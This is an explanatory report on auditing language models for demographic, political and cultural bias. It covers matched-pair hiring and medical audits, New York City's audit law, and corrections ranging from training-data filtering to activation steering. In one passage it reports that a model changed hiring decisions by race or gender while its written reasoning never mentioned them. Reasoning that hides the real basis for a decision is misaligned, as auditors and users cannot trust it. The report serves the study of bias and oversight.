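In a matched-pair audit of an AI system, the auditor changes only a name, group or country in the prompt and compares the answers. Economists used matched pairs to study human recruiters long before anyone tried them on language models.

Suppose an auditor gives a screening model 1,000 pairs of CVs. In each pair, one CV has a typically white American name and the other a typically Black one. The model's decisions are as follows:

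| | Black candidate accepted | Black candidate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White candidate accepted | 450 | 50 |
| White candidate rejected | 30 | 470 |

The model accepts 50% of the white candidates and 48% of the Black ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.96, well above the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths rule. The model would still pass if it accepted only 40% of the Black candidates. The rule helps regulators decide which gaps to investigate, but it is a poor test of equal treatment. If 10,000 Black people applied, a gap of two percentage points would mean that 200 fewer of them got an interview than if they were accepted at the same rate as white candidates.

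To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor looks only at the 80 pairs with different decisions. If names made no difference, these should divide about equally. McNemar's test compares the number of pairs in which only the white candidate succeeds ($b$) with the number in which only the Black candidate does ($c$):

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|50-30|-1)^2}{80} \approx 4.5$$

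Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. If the auditor had compared 1,000 white applicants with 1,000 unrelated Black applicants and found the same two acceptance rates, the gap would not have been significant, because the two groups could easily differ that much in qualifications.

Small gaps require large samples. If a share $q$ of pairs get different decisions, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $d$ needs about

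$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

pairs. In the example, $q$ is 0.08 and $d$ is 0.02, so the auditor needs about 1,570 pairs. Detecting a gap of one point would take four times as many, and detecting the two-point gap with unrelated applicants would take about 9,800 people in each group. Few employers have that many applicants for one job. If a job attracts 50 white and 50 Black applicants and the software accepts 25 and 18 of them, the ratio is only 0.72, but the gap isn't significant, so regulators would probably not act on it.

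### An audit of 14 models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models from eight companies. They created 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Only the white candidate accepted | Only the Black candidate accepted | Gap in favor of white candidates (percentage points) |
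|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | −0.1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favored white candidates. Nine of the 13 newer models favored Black candidates, though two of those results were weak, and the other four showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favored women. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested no base models and only one older model. Models from several companies are biased in the same direction, so an employer could switch suppliers without removing the bias.

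The four-fifths rule would have flagged almost none of these gaps. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, had a ratio of about 0.93. Only Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, would fail, because it accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79.

A model can have an average gap close to zero and still respond to names. GPT-5.4 mini made different decisions in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The differences cancelled out in the average, but that doesn't help an applicant who loses an interview because of their name. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently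 favoring one group, so an audit that looks only for an average gap might miss the problem.

The result can also depend on which of a model's outputs the auditor tests. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. On average, every model's estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. One of the models was GPT-4o mini, which accepted women for interviews slightly more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit. An employer could therefore conclude that this model favors men or that it favors women, depending on whether the audit tested salary estimates or interview decisions.

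The two audits are not fully comparable, because Keita and colleagues also changed some of the wording. For example, they described the female version of one candidate as an "understanding" professional and the male version as a "technical" one. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

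### Passing a simple test and failing a realistic one

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used a simple CV-screening prompt that told the model not to discriminate. They then kept that instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

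The effect was hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, then came back when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but removing them made little difference.

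One possible reason is that a name can change a decision only when the decision is close. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline candidates, and asking it to pick only the top 10% may create more. This can't be the full explanation, since the company details were sometimes enough by themselves. Whatever the cause, a developer can't certify a model for every employer that might use it, and an employer has to repeat the test when it rewrites its prompt.

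### An audit of medical advice

Auditors have used the same method in medicine. Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine models in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, and their results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the published audit used 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different description of the patient. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, about six from each model for each version of each case.

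The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The pattern appeared in all nine models.

The right answer is harder to identify here than in hiring, because an extra interview is good for a candidate, while an extra invasive procedure can help or harm a patient. A description can also be medically relevant, since a doctor might reasonably ask a homeless patient more questions about mental health. According to the review, clinical guidelines did not support the differences, and it's hard to see how they could justify a sixfold one. But a model might also treat the mention of a patient's sexuality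 as a sign that the doctor considers it important. Stating the patient's sexuality in every version of the test, including "heterosexual", would reduce this problem.

The audit involved no patients, and doctors may ignore bad recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals, which would be closer to real use.

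Auditors also find only the biases they think to test for. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, varied patients' sex, education, income, ethnicity and health insurance. Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. An audit in China that varied only American racial categories would have missed the difference by insurance status.

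### What an auditor gains from more access

Besides checking a model's decisions, auditors can easily read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this reasoning can be misleading. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. The model's reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

An auditor who has a model's weights can test an explanation directly. In another of Karvonen and Marks' experiments, models favored candidates who belonged to an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. A black-box audit could have found this preference but would have struggled to show whether the models were reacting to race or to something else about the colleges. The researchers used separate examples to find the direction in each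 model's internal states that distinguishes Black people from white people, then held that component at its midpoint. The preference for the Black colleges mostly disappeared, which is good evidence that race was the reason.

Training records can show what a classifier learned to predict, which was key to explaining the bias in the American health-care algorithm. For a language model, they might show whether the developer told annotators to prefer certain answers, or whether the model had already been trained on the auditor's questions, in which case a good score would mean very little.

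Deployment logs record what happened to real people. Bommasani and colleagues report that outside researchers, in a study funded by the hiring-software company pymetrics, inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Yet the company's records showed adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested. Both findings can be correct, because seven models are a small sample and job applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

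Logs have weaknesses too. About 60% of the applications in the pymetrics records don't state the applicant's race. Real applicants also aren't matched pairs, so a gap in acceptance rates may partly reflect differences in their qualifications. The best audit would use logs to find the jobs with gaps and then run paired tests on the models for those jobs.

### When developers test their own models

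Developers have all of this access, and some publish tests of political bias. In November 2025, Anthropic released one with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 subjects. Each pair contains two requests for help on the same subject, one from a left-wing position and the other from a right-wing position. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

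OpenAI had published a different kind of test a month earlier. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 subjects, with wording that ranges from neutral to heavily slanted. A model grades each answer for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than its earlier ones.

The two companies chose different standards. A model that writes equally passionate essays for both sides should do well on Anthropic's test but could lose marks on OpenAI's for inflaming the user's views. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, 0.01% is 100,000 answers. The rate among political answers must be higher than the overall rate, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

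A company may choose a standard that its own model meets. Anthropic's results don't look rigged, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude, and Anthropic published the test so that others could run it. But the choice of judge can affect the scores. In a similar test by Amayuelas and colleagues, changing the judge moved the overall score by more than the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

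A bigger problem is that the companies chose to focus both tests on American politics, mostly in English. A model could get a perfect score on either and still give the American drinking age to someone who asks in Japanese, or describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. An outside auditor also has to choose a standard, but several auditors with different standards are less likely to all miss the same biases.

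### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require such audits for commercial products, but notes that the audits cover only differences in outcomes by race and gender. Such an audit wouldn't detect bias against older applicants or people with foreign degrees.

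The law also has a large loophole, because it applies only when a tool plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer that leaves that role to human managers can say it isn't covered, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. This may be one reason audits are so rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders can't tell how many of the other companies broke the law and how many were exempt.

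The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the department had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. An enforcement agency most needs to find these employers, and candidates who don't know that a tool exists can't complain about it.

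The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In 2026, the city also passed a law ordering a study of how automated tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)). Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Such a ban covers unaudited tools, but enforcing it still requires evidence of discrimination.

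### Federal purchasing and the six companies' auditors

The US government has used its buying power to address political bias. An executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality", according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order covers only purchases by agencies, but a developer that changes its main model to comply changes it for every other customer too, unless it makes a separate version.

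Under the order, the buyer, not the developer, chooses the standard. Governments have an interest in how a model describes their policies, and a new administration could define neutrality differently. Publishing the test questions would at least let outsiders check whether the standard favors the party in power.

The newest commitments by AI companies seem to leave out bias. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It names the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the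 year.

The White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Neither report mentions discrimination or political slant, though a company could interpret safety, or the accord's reference to monitoring a model's "alignment", as including them. The auditors might get access to weights and internal records that outside researchers almost never see, and adding paired tests for bias to their work would take comparatively little effort.

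### Auditing each deployer and auditing the model they share

Audits under New York's law cover one employer at a time, which can hide the effect of a shared model. Suppose 20 employers each accept 50% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B. The ratio is 0.84, so all 20 pass the four-fifths rule. If the employers decide independently, about one in 54,000 people from group B who apply to all of them is rejected everywhere. If they all use one model with the same prompt and pass mark for similar jobs, 58% are rejected everywhere. Each employer's audit would report the same results in both cases.

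To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know which employers use the same model and what happened to people who applied to several of them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that records from a single employer can't show whether someone rejected there was also rejected elsewhere. They could study this only because pymetrics shared its records. They also cite a May 2023 figure that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from another vendor, HireVue. A vendor's customer list can miss other employers that rely on the same model, because competing vendors may have built their products on the same language model.

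Lawsuits against vendors come closer to addressing a bias at its shared source. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The ruling doesn't decide whether Workday discriminated. Even a verdict against the company would address unequal treatment but not how many employers depend on the same software.

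As an inexpensive first step, New York could require every published audit to name the underlying model and its version. Anyone could then count how many of the audited tools share a model. Finding out whether the same people fail everywhere would still require linking records from many employers while protecting applicants' privacy.

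## Trials of corrections: data, post-training, prompts and local models

An employer that finds a bias in its screening tool can rewrite the prompt or switch suppliers, but it can't change what the model learned in training. Only the developer can do that, and the change then reaches every customer. Researchers have tried corrections at every stage from the training data to the prompt, and several of these corrections made something else worse.

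### Filtering and rebalancing the training data

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, made one of the most explicit attempts to keep a government's views out of a model. It trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Russian state propaganda was removed in two steps.

They first blocked certain websites across all languages, including Russian state outlets sanctioned by the European Union and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The blocked sites included the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to attract readers. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 topics based on which words occur together. They then deleted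 the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.

The second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian text made up 77.5 billion of the model's 2 trillion training tokens, so if the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 0.2% of the total.

Blocking a list of websites would probably not have been enough, because other sites copy text from state media. But the filter selects text by topic rather than opinion, so it deletes a Russian exile's essay against the war along with an article that justifies it. The team argues that Russian-language text on these subjects is one-sided because Russia punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison. The model can still learn about the war from text in other languages. The team accepts that the filter may have removed some of the social and cultural detail in Russian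 forums.

Tilde describes its compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. That is fair for the sanctioned sites, but Tilde chose the topics itself. A Russian speaker in Riga who uses a product built on the model had no say in either decision. Tilde's reasons seem good, but a government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself. Tilde at least published its criteria, so outsiders can dispute them.

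Nobody knows how much the filter helped. The team ran no tests of political bias and didn't have the resources to train a second model without the filter, since the first took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda. The filter could be tested with less compute by repeating a short part of the training with and without the deleted documents, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with stereotyped pronouns.

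To rebalance its training data, Tilde repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times and gave the languages roughly equal shares at the beginning and end of training. In Tilde's measurements, the model made less than one language error per 100 words of Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2.

The model may also depend less on American material. It scored about the same as two other European models on translated American tests, but about four percentage points higher on national school exams in their original languages. That lead may only reflect a better command of the languages, and Gemma 2 beat all three models on the exams. Another drawback of rebalancing is that a model learns less from a repeated page than from a new one. Only a developer that trains a model from the beginning can apply either correction in full.

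### Preference data from several countries

Post-training is much cheaper to change. When developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, recruiting people from more countries does little to make the result fairer if the answers are all alike. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss and every answer on offer is secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best secular one.

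*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. For most requests, the answers ranged either from traditional and religious to secular, or from emphasizing security to emphasizing personal freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models were given the same requests, their English answers were nearly all on the secular and personal-freedom side, and covered the preferences of only 41% of people.

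When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one. If each answer has the same independent chance $p$ of being traditional, then

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15$$

which gives a $p$ of about 4%. In the other 85% of sets, an annotator's choice says nothing about whether they would have preferred a traditional answer. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it varied the words more than the values. Using answers from 21 different models didn't solve the problem either, since the models lean the same way.

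The researchers told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. They then fine-tuned Llama models to favor particular values. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those trained on the varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

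These win rates show that a model can learn a preference, but they don't measure whether anyone is better off. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for training and also picked the winners in the evaluation. To learn what people prefer, the researchers collected 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 people in the five countries. They published the data, so anyone who can fine-tune an open model can use it.

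In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more countries without hiring annotators. They had language models turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 realistic dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries, then tested the versions on 900 other dilemmas. They scored the versions using national profiles from a different survey, which covered middle managers.

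Training reduced the average distance from the country's profile by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India), with no loss on a test of general knowledge. Telling the original model where the user lived reduced the distance by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country 66% of the time. This probably overstates the difference a user would notice, because the researchers picked dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most. They also asked people which answer was more typical rather than which one they would want.

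### How fitting a country can flatten it

The five national versions differed much less than the countries do. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, so much of the improvement may come from a change that all five versions share. For example, the original model might score 6 on a scale where one country scores 3 and another 5. If training moves the two versions to 4.9 and 5.1, each is closer to its country, but the versions are nearly identical. Testing the Indian version against Japan's profile could check this. If it fits Japan about as well as the Japanese version does, the training has added little that is specific to India.

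Fine-tuning on survey data can also reduce differences of opinion. *Aligned but Flattened* fine-tuned six small models on the World Values Survey, then asked them to answer as particular kinds of people from 14 countries. Their agreement with real respondents rose by about 2 to 12 points out of 100. But a score for how much answers differ between people from different countries fell from between 17 and 32 to below 11 for every model. Real respondents score 37.9. After training, the models picked the most common human answer more often than people do.

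Standard measures of agreement can give a higher score to a model that ignores the minority. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that always answers yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers yes 60% of the time, as the population does, agrees only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A developer who wants to keep the minority's view has to compare the model's whole distribution of answers with the population's, not just count matches.

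### Steering a model from the inside

Anyone who has a model's weights can also adjust its internal states while it answers, with no further training. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it liberal and conservative texts in English and recorded the average internal state for each kind, $\mu_L$ and $\mu_C$, at many points in the network. The direction from conservative to liberal at one of these points is

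$$v = \frac{\mu_L - \mu_C}{\lVert \mu_L - \mu_C \rVert}$$

While the model answers, the method adds $\alpha\sigma v$ to its internal state at the 256 points that best distinguish the two kinds of text. The factor $\sigma$ adjusts for the normal variation at each point, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting $\alpha\sigma v$ instead pushes the model in the conservative direction.

The researchers measured the effect with the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction with all 11 wordings of the instructions. The same English-derived directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model seems to represent politics in partly the same way in different languages. But in some languages the model often stopped giving usable answers. This table shows the average number of unusable answers at a medium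 strength:

| Language | Before steering | Steered towards conservative | Steered towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

A developer who tested only in English would have missed almost all of this damage. Steering also can't correct a slant that varies by topic, like the one Amayuelas and colleagues found, because a single adjustment shifts the model's answers on every topic, including those on which it was already balanced.

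The experiment tested one small model on a Western quiz with forced choices, so it doesn't show how steering would affect ordinary conversation. Customers who rent a model usually can't use the method because they don't have the weights. The researchers warn that someone with the weights could use it to promote an ideology without telling users.

### Naming the user's country

Any deployer can add a line to the prompt that names the user's country. This works best for factual questions, because the model can often give the local answer once the prompt names the country. It changes the values the model expresses much less, according to both the *PLURAL* trial and Wedgwood and colleagues' survey comparisons.

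The effect also varies between models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts that named the user's country in English with prompts that named it in the user's own language. Switching to the user's language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that the prompt's language generally made no significant difference to the values American and Chinese models expressed. A company whose prompt works for one model therefore has to retest it when it changes supplier.

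When a country prompt does change a model's values, it can produce a stereotype. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, compared models with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Telling a model to answer as a member of one of these cultures brought it closer to the people's values, but its answers varied less than theirs and reflected some groups within each culture more than others. A country prompt is safest for questions that have the same answer for everyone in the country, such as what its emergency number is.

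### When a warning against bias removes knowledge

Deployers can also tell a model to avoid stereotypes. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) tested how this instruction affects a model's knowledge of Japanese customs. It used pairs of questions that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki work together, and the model has to say who is older. If that sentence says that Sato is bad with computers, the right answer is that nobody can tell. If it says that Sato will retire first, the right answer is Sato. Other questions require more specific knowledge, such as who bows deeply to whom at work.

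The researchers tested ten models with four prompts intended to reduce bias. When a prompt reduced stereotyped answers, accuracy on the cultural questions usually fell too, in the worst case by 75% of its original level. Across all models and prompts, the two changes had a correlation of 0.61. Accuracy on a test of general common sense, with questions such as which city is the American capital, mostly stayed the same, so a developer who used only that test would have concluded that the prompts were harmless.

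The models lost accuracy largely because they answered "unknown" more often. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on the stereotype questions but only about 2% on the cultural ones. It would have learned to avoid questions about age, gender and rank without learning to tell a prejudice from a good inference.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers trained a Japanese model on questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion from BBQ, a bias test built around American stereotypes. The Japanese test has none of these categories. Stereotyped answers about age, gender and rank became less common, but accuracy on the cultural questions also fell. Correcting a model with American data can therefore make it less accurate in Japan, and an American test would not detect the change.

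The study doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. It covers only 66 pairs of topics, and most of the models scored poorly on the cultural questions before the correction. None of the prompts told the model both to avoid stereotypes and to use facts about Japanese customs, so a prompt that did might preserve more of the cultural knowledge.

### National and regional models

Some governments fund "sovereign" models, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes as a response to the risk of relying on a model with foreign norms. Local institutions trained some of these, such as Switzerland's Apertus, from scratch. Others adapt a foreign model, which is much cheaper. For example, Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, includes versions built on Alibaba's Qwen.

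The best evidence on whether this changes a model's values comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones. With an ordinary prompt, every Indian model was further from the average Indian than the average American was, on a map of national values drawn from ten survey questions. The paper also tested the models on 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and none leaned significantly towards Indian opinion. Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built on a French model from Mistral, leaned further towards American opinion than the French model did.

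Local training doesn't reliably add knowledge of local culture either. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues compared four Indian models with the models they were built on. Yamamoto and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for Swallow, a group of Japanese models built on Meta's Llama:

| Original model | Local model | Original's accuracy on local culture | Local model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
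| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra (India) | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata (India) | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta (India) | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M (India) | 81% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swallow 8B (Japan) | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Swallow 70B (Japan) | 53% | 51% |

The small differences mean little. The Indian test has only 46 questions about India, so a difference of two percentage points is about one question. For Japan, the table shows the versions trained to follow instructions. Without that training, Swallow 70B did clearly better than the original (48% compared with 37%), while Swallow 8B again did slightly worse. Overall, these developers did not get the cultural knowledge they might have expected, though the two Swallow models in the table did improve on general common sense in Japanese, from 80% to 90% for the smaller and from 92% to 94% for the larger.

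A model can therefore become better at a language without learning much more about the people who speak it. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in pre-training. This fits the *PLURAL* trial, where a small Llama model moved towards Indian values after training on data about those values. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a related explanation, that explicit cultural content becomes much scarcer in later training stages.

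The problem also appeared when 115 Indians used AI suggestions to write short texts about subjects such as their favorite festival. Suggestions from Sarvam-M made the writing more Western or more exotic, much as GPT-4o's did. The Indian models in this research are small and no longer new, and a larger model trained from scratch on Indian text might do better.

Another advantage of a national model, even one that starts with foreign biases, is that its developer can change it without waiting for a foreign company, and no foreign company can suddenly change it. But if every ministry and school in the country uses it, the country still relies on a single model.

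### One correction for everyone, or many separate ones

Suppose 100 companies use a model that underrates older job applicants, and any attempt to correct it has a 10% chance of doing harm. If each company writes its own correction, about ten companies do harm. If the developer makes one correction for all of them, there is a 90% chance that no company does harm and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The average is ten companies in both cases, but if the shared correction does harm, older applicants have no unaffected company among the 100 to apply to.

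Separate corrections aren't necessarily better. A developer can pay for far more testing than a small employer, so it should be less likely to make a mistake. Many deployers would never make a correction. If the bias comes from the training data, a correction by the developer may be the only one that reaches most users.

But a developer tests only for the harms it has thought of. Users soon noticed Gemini's images of Black Vikings, but a model that had become worse at judging rank in a Japanese office would attract much less attention. If every product changes on the same day, there is also no unchanged product to compare them with.

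Developers could reduce this risk by releasing a correction to a few customers first, announcing what they changed and keeping the old version available. A Japanese company could then run its own questions on both versions before switching. Companies that run their own copies of an open model already control when they switch, but some will never install the correction.

### What a corrected model should say

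All these trials need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. The disagreement is about values, so better measurements can't settle it, though they can show what each choice would involve.

Neutrality appeals to companies that serve people of every political opinion. In the Indian study, some local models leaned towards neither country, and the researchers counted this as a failure because those models were built for Indians. Someone also has to decide which positions a neutral answer lies between. Russia restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights, while EU law prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation. An answer halfway between the two would satisfy neither side, and many people would not call it neutral.

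A second possible target is the opinion of the local majority. *LKValues* (2026) used a survey to identify 40 values that most Sri Lankans endorse, then built training data around them. This gives local people more influence than a foreign company's guess would, but it also commits the developer to whatever the majority thinks. In the survey behind the Indian study, 53% of Indians thought military rule would be a good way to govern India, and 28% thought it would be bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. That is a poor prediction of Indian opinion, but many Indians would not want a chatbot to recommend military rule.

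Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their data includes arguments for bribery and for giving men more right to a job than women, wherever survey respondents held those views. Training hardly changed the models' responses on gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change. The researchers leave open whether a closer match to respondents' views would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

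Surveys are also an uncertain guide to what people want. In a country that punishes dissent, some people won't tell an interviewer what they think. Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. A model could therefore match a national survey and still give advice that few people in the country would endorse.

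A model can present several views side by side instead of choosing one, and Zhang and colleagues showed that a single instruction is enough to make it do so. This keeps minority views visible, whereas always giving the majority's answer hides them. But somebody still has to decide which views to include, and long lists are a poor answer to practical questions. Someone who asks for the emergency number in Spain doesn't need to read about 911 as well.

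Letting users choose respects differences within a country, since a secular Indian and a religious one could each get the reply they prefer. But most people never change a default setting, so the developer's choice would still apply to most users. If the model instead uses people's names or languages to guess what they want, it is stereotyping them. Yao and colleagues add that individual preferences can't settle questions that involve other people, such as how to behave at a relative's funeral. A user's choice may also conflict with the deployer's, for example when a government runs the service and wants the official position presented.

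A developer doesn't have to use the same target for every question. A model should take the drinking age from local law, and its advice about a funeral should start from local custom but leave room for families who do things differently. On military rule, it could report what Indians think and set out the arguments without adopting the majority's view. The hardest cases are those where people disagree about what kind of question it is. Some see a woman's right to work as a matter of local custom, while others see it as a right that no majority can remove. The developer has to take a position on that, and if the model is used in a hundred countries, the same position applies in all of them.
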